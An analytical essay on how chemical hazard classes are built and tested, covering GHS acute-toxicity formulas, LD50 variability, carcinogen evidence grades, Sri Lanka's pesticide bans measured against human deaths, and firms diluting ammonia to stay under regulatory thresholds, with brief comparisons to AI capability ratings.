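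A pure substance with an ATE of 100 mg/kg belongs in Category 3. If it makes up 50% of a mixture with a harmless solvent, the right-hand side of the formula is 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5, so the mixture's ATE is 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 mg/kg, which is still in Category 3. At 33.3%, the ATE is 300 mg/kg, the upper limit of the category. Between about 33% and 5%, the mixture belongs in Category 4, and its label no longer needs the skull and crossbones. Below 5%, the ATE is above 2,000 mg/kg, and in the European Union or an American workplace the mixture needs no acute-toxicity label. This gives firms a reason to dilute their products. If a firm sells the same amount of the substance in larger bottles, each mouthful is less dangerous, but the firm still puts just as much poison into people's homes.

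Suppliers often lack an exact LD50, since two of the OECD's three current test methods give only a range. The United Nations then prescribes a fixed value towards the strict end of the range, which for Category 3 is 100 mg/kg. If a substance's true LD50 is 250 mg/kg, a supplier who knows only that it is in Category 3 must count it as 100, and can get the product into Category 4 only by diluting the substance below 33%. With a measured value of 250, the supplier could do so at any concentration below 83%, so a more precise test can be worth paying for.

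If ingredients of unknown toxicity make up more than 10% of the mixture, the supplier subtracts their percentage from the 100 on the left-hand side. For example, a product might contain 20% of a substance with an ATE of 100, 40% water and 40% of an untested ingredient. If the supplier ignored the untested ingredient, the ATE would be 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500 mg/kg, in Category 4. With the correction, it is 60 ÷ 0.2 = 300 mg/kg, in Category 3. In effect, the rule treats the unknown part as being as toxic as the rest of the mixture, on average.

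The formula adds up the ingredients' separate effects, so it misses cases where one ingredient makes another more poisonous. OSHA requires classifiers to consider any information they have about such interactions. It allows a milder category for ingredients that counteract each other only if enough data support it. Such data are often missing, and the United Nations describes predicting interactions as "extremely difficult".

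### How often a repeat test gives the same category

A category is a poor basis for legal duties if a second laboratory would probably assign a different one. Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) checked for this problem in *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies*, using data on up to 2,441 chemicals, each with at least two different recorded results in rats. They combined results from several databases and removed apparent duplicates and errors, such as a range of 500–2,000 mg/kg recorded as the single value 5,002,000.

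They then calculated that a further study had, on average, about a 60% chance of putting a chemical in the same category as an earlier one. The table groups their results by whether the further study gave a category that was the same, stricter or milder.

| Category in the first study | Same category | Stricter | Milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | – | 47% |
| 2 | 49% | 8% | 43% |
| 3 | 62% | 7% | 31% |
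| 4 | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% | – |

Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. After a result in Category 3, for instance, 36% of further results fell in Category 2 or 4 and only about 2% in Category 1 or 5. After a result in Category 2, 3 or 4, a further study was more likely to give a milder category than a stricter one. One likely reason is that most of the chemicals were only weakly toxic. When weak poisons far outnumber strong ones, a result in a strict category is more likely to overstate a chemical's toxicity by chance than a result in a mild category is to understate it.

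A few disagreements were very large. Two studies of iridium tetrachloride gave LD50s of 4.67 and 1,560 mg/kg, which put it in Category 1 and Category 4 respectively. Karmaus and colleagues found nothing in the chemicals' structure, physical properties or uses that explained the variation. They concluded that it probably comes from the animals or from differences in how laboratories run the test. They couldn't separate the two because the databases seldom recorded details such as the strain, age or sex of the rats.

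The 60% figure may be somewhat too low. The databases rarely identified the original study, so the team could not tell whether three entries of "above 2,000 mg/kg" came from three laboratories or from one study copied three times. They kept only one such entry, which must have removed some genuine agreement. But a few recorded values may have been copied from a similar chemical without a new test, which would make the results look more consistent than they are.

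For the 1,885 chemicals with exact LD50s, the team also estimated a margin of uncertainty. They measured how far each chemical's results typically lay from their median, took a representative value across all the chemicals, and multiplied it by 2.5. The resulting margin was ±0.24 on a logarithmic scale, which is the same as multiplying or dividing the LD50 by 1.74. A measured LD50 of 300 mg/kg could therefore be anything from about 173 mg/kg, well inside Category 3, to about 521 mg/kg, well inside Category 4.

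Much of a category can be within the margin of a boundary. Category 3 runs from 50 to 300 mg/kg, but only measured values between about 87 and 173 are outside the margin at both ends. That range is 38% of the category on a logarithmic scale. Category 5 is so narrow that every value in it is within the margin of at least one end. The margin describes a typical chemical, so it would not have covered iridium tetrachloride.

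Large errors are uncommon, so the categories still separate very strong poisons from weak ones. But a difference of one category is weak evidence that two products really differ in toxicity, even though it is enough to change a label or a legal duty.

### Three designs inside one system

In the acute toxicity class, the effect is fixed and the dose varies. Other GHS classes use different designs, so "Category 2" means different things in different classes.

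The skin irritation test fixes the dose and measures the effect. A laboratory puts the substance on the skin of up to three animals for up to four hours, then scores redness and swelling out of 4 at 24, 48 and 72 hours. An average of at least 2.3 in two of three animals puts the substance in Category 2 (irritant). An average from 1.5 to just under 2.3 puts it in Category 3 (mild irritant), which some authorities don't use.

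The cutoff of 2.3 was another compromise. The European Union had used 2.0, but the OECD group raised it because it had added other ways for a substance to qualify as an irritant and wanted to make room for the mild category. In the group's sample data, the higher cutoff reduced the share of substances that counted as irritants on the score alone from 59% to 34%. Another 34% or so became mild irritants.

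The GHS grades substances that destroy skin, rather than irritate it, by how long contact must last to cause the damage. Subcategory 1A is for damage after contact of three minutes or less, 1B for up to an hour and 1C for up to four hours. The GHS grades eye effects by whether they heal. Category 1 is for damage that does not fully reverse, and Category 2 is for irritation that does.

The hazard class for damage to specific organs after a single dose combines both approaches. Under the European Union's rule, as reproduced in REACH Online's *Classification criteria for substances*, a substance must first cause a significant toxic effect short of death. The dose then helps to set the category. For swallowed substances, an effect at 300 mg/kg or less points to Category 1, and an effect between 300 and 2,000 mg/kg points to Category 2. These doses are for guidance, so experts can depart from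 them. Category 3 covers temporary effects such as drowsiness or irritated airways and has no dose limits. A substance must do serious enough harm at a low enough dose to reach the top category, so this class is the closest of the three designs to a grade of overall danger.

The tests behind these classes also vary in how well they repeat. Testers recognise severe damage or healthy tissue more reliably than they distinguish degrees of irritation. Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies*, reviewed 27 publications. In one analysis of the rabbit eye test, a repeat study confirmed a finding of serious damage 73% of the time and a finding of no classifiable effect 94% of the time. For the two grades between them, the figures were 33% for irritation and 16% for mild irritation. In two other analyses that merged those grades into one,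 agreement was 71% and 88%. Skin tests showed a similar pattern, with 86% agreement on corrosive substances and 45% on mild irritants.

For longer studies, agreement on whether a chemical damaged a given organ ranged from 39% to 90%. For cancer, agreement between rats and mice was 36% in one analysis and 74% in another. This gap suggests that the result depends heavily on which studies the analysts chose and how they compared them. The review does not support ranking the tests, because its figures come from different kinds of analysis and sometimes from overlapping data.

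Karmaus and colleagues warn against treating variability as proof that a test is invalid. Animals differ, and a test with scattered results can still be right on average. Consistent results also don't guarantee that a test is right about people. They wanted to set a fair standard for animal-free methods. If one rat study predicts the next only 60% of the time, regulators can't reasonably expect a computer model to predict rat studies much better.

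### Carcinogens: a grade for the evidence

In the cancer class, the categories show how strong the evidence is, not how potent the substance is or how bad the cancer is. Category 1A is for substances known to cause cancer in people, based mostly on human studies. Category 1B is for substances that experts presume to do so, based mostly on animal studies, and Category 2 is for suspected carcinogens with less convincing evidence. *Assigning hazard categories*, a guide from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), lists the labels as "May cause cancer" for Category 1 and "Suspected of causing cancer" for Category 2.

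A move from Category 2 to Category 1 means that experts have become more confident that the substance can cause cancer at some dose, not that it causes more cancers or causes them at lower doses. A weak carcinogen that researchers have studied for decades can be in Category 1A, while a far more potent one with only a few studies is in Category 2. OSHA states in its rule that the classification gives no information about the level of cancer risk from using a substance.

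*The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk* (Doe, Boobis and colleagues, 2021) cites European Union guidance that the dose needed to cause tumours in animals varies by a factor of up to a billion from one carcinogen to another. The LD50s that Karmaus and colleagues collected in 2022 varied less, from 0.02 to 10,000 mg/kg, a factor of 500,000. The GHS divides that range of LD50s into five categories, but it does not divide carcinogens by potency.

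The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, also grades evidence. It calls an agent carcinogenic (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (Group 2A), possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B) or not classifiable (Group 3). IARC says that "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative meaning. In October 2015, it put processed meat in Group 1, which already included tobacco smoking. The evidence is strong for both, but smoking causes far more cancer.

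The weedkiller glyphosate is the best-known example of the confusion this can cause. In March 2015, IARC put it in Group 2A, based on limited evidence of cancer in humans, mainly a cancer of the lymphatic system, and sufficient evidence in animals. In November, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. In May 2016, a joint expert meeting of the FAO and the World Health Organization, IARC's parent body, found glyphosate unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. Many readers thought these verdicts flatly contradicted each other.

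IARC and the joint meeting could both have been right. IARC asked whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all, and the joint meeting asked whether the residues in food are enough to cause it. A substance can be a carcinogen at high doses and still pose very little risk at the doses people eat.

The disagreement between IARC and the European authority was more substantial, because both had assessed hazard. IARC relied on publicly available studies and included commercial weedkillers, which contain ingredients besides glyphosate. The European authority concentrated on pure glyphosate and also used unpublished studies from manufacturers. They also weighed some of the shared evidence differently. So the common explanation that IARC assessed hazard and everyone else assessed risk covers only part of the dispute.

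Strength of evidence and degree of danger need separate grades, or at least separate words. When a company gives an AI model a high rating because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, readers can't tell from the rating alone whether the company found the ability or couldn't rule it out.

### Is the quarrel really about hazard and risk?

Regulators have argued for years over whether to control chemicals by hazard or by risk. A hazard-based rule can ban a substance for its properties alone. Under a risk-based rule, the regulator also considers how much of the substance people encounter. Doe and colleagues argue that the trouble comes from hazard classes that allow only a yes or no, and that "hazard versus risk" misdescribes the dispute.

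They distinguish three levels of coding, or ways to condense thousands of test results into something a regulator can use. Level 1 records only whether a substance can cause a given effect. Level 2 sorts substances into several bands by potency, severity or both, as the acute toxicity and skin classes do. Level 3 puts each substance on a continuous scale. Toxicologists usually do this by dividing the dose that has little or no effect by a safety factor, to get an amount that people can safely take in every day.

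On this account, the cancer class is at Level 1 even though it has several categories, because the categories only show how confident experts are that a substance causes cancer. The classes for reproductive harm and inherited mutations work the same way. Regulators treat all substances in each of these classes as if they were equally potent and harmful.

Doe and colleagues think this makes disputes worse in two ways. With only two answers, the classification depends on one boundary, so each side gathers evidence for the answer it wants. Regulators also have to choose between banning a substance and allowing it, even when the evidence might support something in between. The problem is worst for endocrine disruptors, substances that cause harm by interfering with hormones. The European Union generally cannot authorise a pesticide classified as an endocrine disruptor, however much of it is needed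 to do harm. The European Food Safety Authority's scientific committee had advised that regulators could assess the risks of endocrine disruptors as they do for most other substances.

The paper's ten authors include an employee of Syngenta, a pesticide manufacturer, and pesticide makers stand to lose from bans based on hazard alone. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but its main factual support, the billionfold range in potency, comes from European Union guidance. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, a public body, has also warned that replacing risk-based rules with hazard-based ones would produce an "inherently arbitrary and inconsistent" system.

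The European Union already has potency bands for carcinogens, but uses them only to set concentration limits for mixtures. A mixture is normally classified as carcinogenic if it contains a carcinogen above a fixed concentration, such as 0.1%. An expert group pointed out that this limit could be too lax for an extremely potent carcinogen and too strict for a weak one. It proposed measuring potency by the T25, the daily dose that gives tumours to 25% of animals over a lifetime, after allowing for tumours that would have appeared anyway. Like the LD50, the T25 is one point on a dose-response curve.

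| Potency band | T25 (mg per kg of body weight per day) |
|---|---|
| High | Below 1 |
| Medium | 1 to 100 |
| Low | Above 100 |

Experts can then move a substance up a band if, for example, it damages DNA, or down a band if it acts through a mechanism that doesn't occur in humans. The European Union has similar bands for chemicals that harm fertility or unborn children, with boundaries at 4 and 400 mg/kg a day. In both cases, the bands affect only the concentration limits for mixtures. Doe and colleagues want regulators to use the bands for hazard categories too, and point out that this would need no extra animals because the same studies supply the data.

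This proposal is persuasive. Doe and colleagues arguably concede too much, though, when they accept that a yes-or-no class would be justified if no dose were free of harm, as many scientists have long assumed for chemicals that damage DNA. Even if the risk rises in a straight line from zero, the line can be a million times steeper for one chemical than for another, and a regulator would still want to know which chemicals are more dangerous.

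However, potency bands would not have settled the argument over glyphosate, because IARC and the European authority disagreed about whether it is a carcinogen at all. Experts have to agree on that before they can decide how potent it is, so a grade for evidence is still necessary. It becomes a problem when it is the only grade and readers mistake it for a measure of danger.

### The case for classes based on hazard alone

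One good reason to keep exposure out of a hazard class is that information about it is often poor. OSHA tells classifiers that a lack of reported skin injuries in accident or poison-centre records is no reason to leave a substance unclassified, because the exposures behind those records are "generally unknown or uncertain". A substance may have injured nobody because it is mild, or because hardly anyone has touched it. If low exposure led to a milder grade, firms could present missing data as evidence of safety.

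A substance's uses also change. The same solvent may travel by tanker, go into paint at a factory and later turn up in a household cleaner. The manufacturer can't foresee every use, and the driver, the painter and the householder are exposed to very different amounts. A grade that included exposure would have to differ for each of them and change with every new product. The hazard category stays the same wherever the substance is used, and each user or regulator can add what they know about the exposure. The United Nations text includes an annex that authorities can use, after classifying the hazard, to label consumer products according to the likelihood of injury.

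Identifying a hazard is also separate from deciding what to do about it. Toxicologists can judge whether a chemical causes tumours in rats, but they have no special authority on the political question of whether to accept a small cancer risk in return for cheaper food. IARC made the distinction clearer in 2019 by changing the title of its report series from the evaluation of carcinogenic "risks" to the identification of carcinogenic "hazards".

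These arguments are strong for labels and data sheets, which inform people and leave the next decision to them. They are weaker when a class automatically leads to a ban, because then nobody separately weighs the risk. A ban based on hazard alone can still make sense if exposure is very hard to control or the harm would be irreversible, but a regulator has to make that case for each substance.

The arguments also don't justify leaving potency out. Potency, unlike exposure, is a property of the substance, and toxicologists can often estimate it from the same animal studies that revealed the hazard. The GHS already grades poisons that kill at a single dose by their potency. It could grade carcinogens by potency too, and the classification would still be based entirely on hazard.

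## Pesticide poisoning in Sri Lanka: hazard classes checked against human deaths

Grading poisons by their LD50 in rats assumes that ranking them by potency in rats roughly matches ranking them by danger to people. Toxicologists can rarely check this assumption because they cannot run the same experiment on people. In Sri Lanka, however, pesticides were for decades the main means of suicide. Researchers there recorded which pesticide each of thousands of hospital patients had swallowed and how many died, and the government used the results to decide which pesticides to ban.

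### The WHO pesticide classes

The World Health Organization (WHO) has sorted pesticides by acute hazard since the 1970s. *The WHO Recommended Classification of Pesticides by Hazard* (WHO, 2019) has four main classes. Class Ia is for the most dangerous pesticides, Ib and II are for progressively less dangerous ones, and III is for those that pose only a slight hazard. A further group contains pesticides unlikely to present an acute hazard in normal use.

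WHO assigns a pesticide's class mainly by its LD50 in rats, for swallowing and for skin contact, using whichever route gives the more hazardous class. WHO (2009) began aligning the cut-offs with those of the GHS. Classes Ia and Ib now match GHS Categories 1 and 2, while class II covers both Category 3 and Category 4. The most toxic pesticides in class II can be 40 times as potent in rats as the least toxic, compared with 10 times for swallowed solids under the older rules.

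*Influence of pesticide regulation on acute poisoning deaths in Sri Lanka* (Roberts, Karunarathna and colleagues, 2003) points out that WHO designed the classes for people who work with pesticides, not for comparing products in self-poisoning. The class of an active ingredient is only a starting point, because a product's final class depends on its formulation (its strength and physical form), according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace health. WHO's rules also allow it to reclassify a pesticide if the danger to people differs from what the LD50 indicates, but in practice regulators have mostly relied on the rat data.

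### What happened to 9,302 patients

Dawson, Eddleston and colleagues (2010), in *Acute Human Lethal Toxicity of Agricultural Pesticides*, followed patients at two rural referral hospitals in Sri Lanka from 2002 to 2008. The hospitals served a farming area of 1.1 million people. The study included all 9,302 people over 12 who arrived after deliberately swallowing a single pesticide. Half were 28 or younger, and two-thirds were male. Study doctors enrolled patients on arrival and recorded their outcomes, while the hospitals' own physicians decided on treatment.

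Doctors identified the pesticide in 7,461 patients from what the patient or relatives told them, the transfer letter or the bottle. Blood tests were available for 808 of these patients and confirmed the identification in about 95% of cases. In most of the rest, the amount of pesticide in the blood was probably too small to detect.

Overall, 10.1% of the patients died. The table covers the 16 products that at least 100 patients had swallowed and uses the WHO classes of the time.

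| WHO class | Products | Share of patients who died, by product | Share who died, all products combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ib | 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| II | 9 | 5.8% to 42.7% | 16.4% |
| III | 3 | 1.9% to 10.9% | 6.3% |
| Below III | 3 | 0.8% to 2.9% | 2.3% |

From class II downwards, the average death rate among patients fell with each class, so the rat data were of some use in predicting human deaths. But within class II, the death rate for the deadliest product was seven times that for the least deadly. One class III product had a higher death rate than four of the nine in class II. The class Ib product, ranked the most dangerous in the table, had a lower death rate than any product in class II or III.

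Three of the class II products had almost the same LD50 in rats, but they killed 7.6%, 20.6% and 42.7% of the patients who took them. Each figure comes from more than 500 patients, so chance can't explain the gaps. Age and sex can't explain them either, because adjusting for both made the gaps wider.

Some people with mild poisoning never reached these hospitals. This would make the least toxic products look deadlier than they are, so the true differences between products are probably larger. Earlier studies in India and Taiwan gave broadly similar figures for the few products they had in common with this one.

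In *Case fatality of agricultural pesticides after self-poisoning in Sri Lanka*, Buckley, Fahim and colleagues (2021) extended the study to nine hospitals and 34,902 patients, including the original 9,302. The larger study also found only a "modest relationship" between a pesticide's WHO class and its case fatality, the share of poisoned patients who die. Within class II, case fatality ranged from zero to 41.8%.

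### Why the rats were a poor guide

Rodents are better than people at breaking down organophosphates, a large family of insecticides that act on the nervous system, so a rat can survive a dose that, relative to body weight, would kill a person. Because this difference varies from chemical to chemical, a ranking based on rats may not hold for people.

Rats in an LD50 test also get no treatment. A hospital patient may get an antidote, a ventilator or both, which help a lot with some poisons and hardly at all with others. Two pesticides equally toxic to untreated rats can therefore kill very different proportions of hospital patients. Treatment also depends on the hospital. Dawson and colleagues thought the 10.9% case fatality of one class III product was unexpectedly high, because its effects should be fairly easy to treat. But rural hospitals often lacked the equipment to monitor the treatment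 and had trouble getting the antidote.

The strength of the product sold also matters, and it explains the odd result for class Ib. In rats, the class Ib ingredient was about 30 times as potent as a close chemical relative in class II. But manufacturers sold it as weak granules and the relative as a concentrated liquid, which killed ten times as large a share of patients. The mismatch comes less from the WHO scheme than from applying an ingredient's class to every product that contains it. Regulators can also use this effect to reduce deaths. Case fatality for one herbicide fell from 50% to 23% before its ban, and Buckley and colleagues think the likely causes were a new formulation and a legal limit on its concentration.

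Finally, the Sri Lankan figures are not adjusted for the amount swallowed. An experimenter sets the dose a rat receives, but a person in distress takes an unplanned amount of whatever is within reach. Case fatality therefore depends on potency, product strength, amount taken and medical care, which makes it closer to a measure of risk than of hazard. That combination matters to a government trying to reduce deaths, but it is less useful to a company labelling chemicals for export, because the same product could have a different fatality rate at a different hospital.

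### Bans by class, then bans by outcome

Sri Lanka's early bans followed the WHO classes. The government cut imports of class I organophosphates by a quarter each year from 1991 and banned them for routine farm use in January 1995. At the main hospital in Anuradhapura, a farming district, yearly pesticide deaths fell from 150–170 in 1991–92 to 100–120 in 1995–96.

Many farmers then switched to a cheap class II insecticide. It was classed as safer than what they had used before, but doctors found poisoning with it far harder to treat. It caused one death at the Anuradhapura hospital in 1994 and 50 in 1998. The government banned it that year, and by 2001 deaths from it had fallen to three. But Roberts and colleagues found that total pesticide deaths at the hospital were about as high at the end of the decade as in 1991, mostly because of other class II products.

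The early bans helped. More people were poisoning themselves, but national case fatality for pesticides fell from 11% to 8% after 1991. Still, the government could not tell from hazard class alone which substitutes to worry about.

The next bans were based on human data from the hospital study. In January 2008, the government decided to withdraw three class II pesticides that together accounted for 17.6% of the study's patients and 47% of the deaths. Their WHO class did not distinguish them from dozens of other products. The government phased out imports between 2008 and 2011, and case fatality for all pesticide poisonings fell from 10.5% in 2002–06 to 3.7% in 2013–19.

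Between 2013 and 2016, Sri Lanka banned four more pesticides for reasons unrelated to acute poisoning. These were much less deadly than the previous three. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) compared the two rounds of bans using data on 79,780 patients who had taken poisons of any kind. Pesticide case fatality dropped by 67% after the first round. After the second, it roughly doubled from its new low level (margin of error 1.4 to 2.8 times), probably because other pesticides again replaced the banned ones. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* (2020) describes a shift to two insecticides with a higher case fatality than one of the just-banned pesticides.

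Targeted bans also seem to have harmed farmers little. Our World in Data's *Bans on highly toxic pesticides* (2025) shows no sudden drop in rice yields after any of them. In 2021, by contrast, the government stopped all imports of pesticides and fertilisers for other reasons, including a shortage of foreign currency. Yields fell sharply, and the government reversed the policy within seven months.

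### Did the bans cause the fall in suicides?

*Policymaking 'under the radar'*, a case study of Sri Lanka's pesticide policy, reports that the country's suicide rate fell from 47 per 100,000 people in 1995, among the highest in the world, to 24 in 2005. In *Reflections on the trends of suicide in Sri Lanka, 1997–2022*, Bandara, Wickrama and colleagues (2024) used police records to calculate a rate of 15 for 2022. The figures may not be exactly comparable, but the fall is too large for differences in method to explain.

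Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, estimated how much of the later decline followed the 2008–2011 bans. They compared actual suicides with a projection of the 2001–2010 trend. In 2015, there were about 940 fewer pesticide suicides than projected, but this was partly offset by more suicides than projected by other methods. Overall, there were about 500 fewer suicides than projected, with an uncertainty range of 190 to 830.

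A trend projection for one country is weak evidence on its own, as Knipe and colleagues themselves warn. The bans were national, so no region could serve as a control. Hospitals improved over the same years, and case fatality fell somewhat even for pesticides that stayed on sale. Many of the evaluations also share authors, several of whom had argued for the bans.

The more detailed evidence makes a stronger case that the bans reduced deaths. Deaths from particular products fell soon after the government removed them. Case fatality dropped steeply after the bans on deadly products and rose after the bans on milder ones, which a general improvement in medicine or the economy would not explain. Over 30 years, pesticide regulation tracked the decline in suicide more closely than employment, divorce, total pesticide use or civil conflict did. The mechanism is also plausible. Many self-poisonings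 are impulsive responses to a crisis, and few of the young people involved want to die, so a less toxic product in the house gives them a better chance of surviving.

Evaluations from 2025 mostly support this reading. *Trends of poisoning types in Sri Lanka* (Rubbo, Rajapakse and colleagues, 2025) used national hospital records instead of data from the research hospitals. Pesticide case fatality halved between 2008 and 2012 and rose slightly after the second round of bans. In the national records, case fatality was 18–20% in 2004–06, nearly twice the level in the research hospitals, so the trend is more trustworthy than the level. *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (2025), a systematic review, covers four newer studies from low- and middle-income countries, all of which found that pesticide suicides fell after restrictions, even allowing for earlier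 trends.

Other results are more mixed. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (2025), an overview of nine reviews on pesticides, rates five of them critically low in quality. Our World in Data reports no fall in Nepal, where banned products still circulate. In India, three years after a ban, pesticide suicides were 48% lower than expected, but total suicides were only 10% lower. In Sri Lanka, the suicide rate among men has been rising since 2016 because of other methods.

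The bans very probably caused a large part of the fall in pesticide deaths, and a smaller but still substantial part of the fall in all suicides. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2026, Sri Lanka's health minister said the bans had helped to cut suicides by nearly 70% (Daily Mirror, 2026). That figure is roughly the whole decline, and nobody has shown that the bans caused all of it.

### Correcting a class with outcome data

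Miller and Bhalla (2010), in *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, called on WHO to reclassify the three pesticides immediately. The 2019 edition of WHO's classification still had all three in class II. Buckley and colleagues propose that any pesticide that kills more than 5% of the people who swallow it should count as highly hazardous. But a product could then pass in a country with good intensive care and fail in one without it. A regulator could deal with this by using data from rural hospitals with few resources, where most of the deaths occur. That seems better than continuing to rely on tests in untreated rats.

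Tests of AI models also use proxies. A company may test a model on benchmark tasks, or with volunteers who mean no harm, and infer what a real attacker could do with it. A ranking based on these tests could fail for the same reasons as the WHO classes. The proxy may not match the skill of real attackers, the released product may differ from the version tested, and defenders may be able to stop only some kinds of attack. Two models with the same score could therefore cause very different amounts of harm.

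For catastrophic misuse, however, AI developers have almost no outcome data that could reveal such an error. Dawson and colleagues could correct the pesticide classes because 943 of their patients had died in separate cases, from causes that doctors could identify. AI developers cannot wait for a comparable number of engineered pandemics before checking their ratings. Fraud and routine hacking are common enough for investigators to count the victims and check a model's rating against them, but a rating that is accurate for fraud may still be wrong for biological weapons.

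## How firms stay below chemical thresholds

After Sri Lanka banned one group of pesticides, farmers bought others, some of them also deadly. Industrial firms adapt to rules too. When legal duties begin at a certain strength, quantity or hazard category, a firm just above the threshold can often save money by moving just below it. It can dilute a chemical, store less of it, replace it, or present evidence for a milder grade.

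Threshold gaming means making a change in order to fall below a threshold. The motive is hard to prove because the same change can have a good reason. For example, a plant manager may choose a weaker solution because a spill would do less harm. The motive also doesn't determine the effect, since a firm that only wants to avoid paperwork may still make its neighbours safer. A change that lowers the grade helps the neighbours only if it also lowers the risk.

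### Ammonia at 19%

Power plants that burn fuel produce nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Many plants remove them by injecting ammonia into the exhaust, where it reacts with the nitrogen oxides over a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. A plant can buy ammonia nearly pure, as a gas liquefied under pressure, or dissolved in water. Breathing enough ammonia can kill, so a leak from a large tank may endanger people outside the plant.

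The US Risk Management Program covers sites that hold more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals. Operators must estimate how far a worst-case release could reach, run an accident-prevention programme and file a plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For solutions that are at least 20% ammonia by weight, these duties begin at 20,000 pounds (about 9 tonnes) of dissolved ammonia. A site can hold any amount of a weaker solution without entering the programme. Three acids have similar cut-offs: hydrochloric acid at 37%, hydrofluoric acid at 50% and nitric acid at 80%.

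EPA proposed the 20% cut-off in 1993 to cover the solutions that industry commonly bought in bulk, which usually contained at least that much ammonia. It kept the figure in 1994 because those solutions gave off enough vapour to meet the rule's test for volatility. The cut-off therefore reflects what was on the market, and nothing about ammonia changes sharply at 20%.

Suppliers also sell a grade just below the threshold. EPA's pollution control cost manual (2017) reports that plants using dissolved ammonia generally buy it at about 29%, but that some use 19%. In California, the weaker grade has become the usual one. *The Nonfrigid Side of CalARP* (Dong, Escobedo and Le, 2025), a training presentation by local inspectors, gives 19.5% as the most common strength for pollution control. The inspectors write "WHY?" next to the figure, then list legal limits.

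| | Nearly pure ammonia | 29% solution | 19% solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal programme begins at | 10,000 lb | 20,000 lb of dissolved ammonia | No limit applies |
| California's programme begins at | 500 lb | 500 lb of dissolved ammonia | 500 lb of dissolved ammonia |
| Weight to deliver per pound of ammonia | 1 lb | 3.4 lb | 5.3 lb |
| Yearly operating cost, compared with pure ammonia | – | 33% higher | 50% higher |

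A single estimate of operating costs in the EPA manual implies that a plant pays about 13% more a year to run on 19% solution than on 29%, mainly because it pays to transport more water. A plant that accepts this extra cost must be getting something in return, such as a safer tank, an easier local permit or freedom from the federal programme. Suppliers very probably chose 19.5% with the 20% line in mind, but that doesn't show why any particular plant bought it.

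Plant records seldom show how or why a plant stays below a threshold either. Contra Costa Health's *RMP* page for a gas-fired plant in Crockett, California, lists its dissolved ammonia as regulated by the state programme but not by the federal one. The plant may use a weak solution or keep a small stock, but the listing does not give the strength, the amount or the reason.

Diluting ammonia makes a spill at the plant less severe. At 27°C, the vapour pressure of pure ammonia is about ten times atmospheric pressure, so it rushes out of a broken tank as gas. The vapour pressure of a 29% solution at that temperature is about equal to atmospheric pressure, so the liquid is close to boiling. A 19% solution gives off less vapour. Replacing pure ammonia with the 19% grade is therefore a large improvement, and replacing the 29% grade is a smaller one. Going from 20.5% to 19.5% would make almost no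 physical difference, but it would remove the same federal duties.

Weaker solutions also need more deliveries. A risk analysis for the Lodi Energy Center, in San Joaquin County's *Transportation of Ammonia Risk Analysis*, allowed for up to 24 ammonia deliveries a year. It multiplied 73.9 miles of loaded driving a year by 0.19 releases per million miles on rural two-lane roads and by an 8.9% chance that a release would kill more than ten people, which gave a risk of about 1.3 in a million a year. San Joaquin County's file concludes that this risk is not significant because it is below the California Energy Commission's limit of 10 in a million. If a plant with 24 deliveries of 29% solution switched to 19%, it would need about 37 deliveries, and the same calculation would give 1.9 in a million.

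However, the plant's developer prepared the analysis and counted only the last three miles of each trip, from the motorway exit to the gate. If each truck drove 100 miles, the result would be about 13 in a million even at the urban freeway accident rate, the lowest in the analysis. That is above the Commission's limit. The figures are crude because they describe hazardous cargoes in general and ignore both wind dispersing the gas and the milder effects of a weak solution. Still, they show that dilution moves part of the risk from the plant's neighbours to people along the road, most of whom are left out of an analysis that stops at the motorway exit.

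A plant below 20% also escapes the federal requirement for a prevention programme, which might have stopped a spill. The thresholds do not limit operators' general duty under federal law to prevent accidents, according to state regulations published by CalEPA (2024). But that duty doesn't require them to file a plan, so inspectors have less to check before something goes wrong.

California's own programme does not use the federal 20% cutoff. According to the California Office of Emergency Services' *California Accidental Release Prevention Program Frequently Asked Questions*, a toxic ingredient is exempt only if it makes up less than 1% of the mixture or has a vapour pressure under 10 millimetres of mercury. Ammonia at 19.5% meets neither condition. Dong and colleagues calculate that a 12,000-gallon tank of it contains about 18,000 pounds of ammonia, 36 times the state limit. Operators in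 California therefore cannot leave the state programme by diluting from 29% to 19.5%. Plants there use the weaker grade anyway, perhaps because of the federal cutoff and perhaps because it is safer.

A concentration limit is easier to avoid if it applies to each ingredient separately, unlike the GHS mixture formula, which adds the ingredients together. The campaign group EWG (2021) pointed out such a gap in the Toxics Release Inventory, the public US register of industrial pollution. Congress had set a reporting limit of 100 pounds for certain fluorinated chemicals, but EPA's rules exempted any that made up less than 1% of a mixture. A site could process 100,000 pounds of a mixture containing three such chemicals at 0.9% each and report none of them, even though 900 pounds of each is nine times the limit. EWG showed that firms could do this, but not that any had blended a product to avoid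 reporting. Such blending would not have reduced the amount of the chemicals or anyone's contact with them. EPA removed the exemption for these chemicals in 2023.

### Smaller stocks and the line on quantity

A firm that wants to keep its 29% solution can store less of it. In an exercise at the California CUPA Training Conference (2020), inspectors considered a power plant whose tank held 19,700 pounds of ammonia, 300 pounds under the federal limit. The plant may be invented, so the example is not evidence that firms avoid the limit this way. SAFTENG's *EPA RMP citations @ University powerplant’s SCR*, a post on a trade website, describes a real case in which EPA penalised a state university for storing more than 20,000 pounds of ammonia in 29% solution without meeting the programme's requirements. The ammonia served a single 9.6-megawatt diesel generator, and a somewhat smaller stock would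 have kept the university out of the programme.

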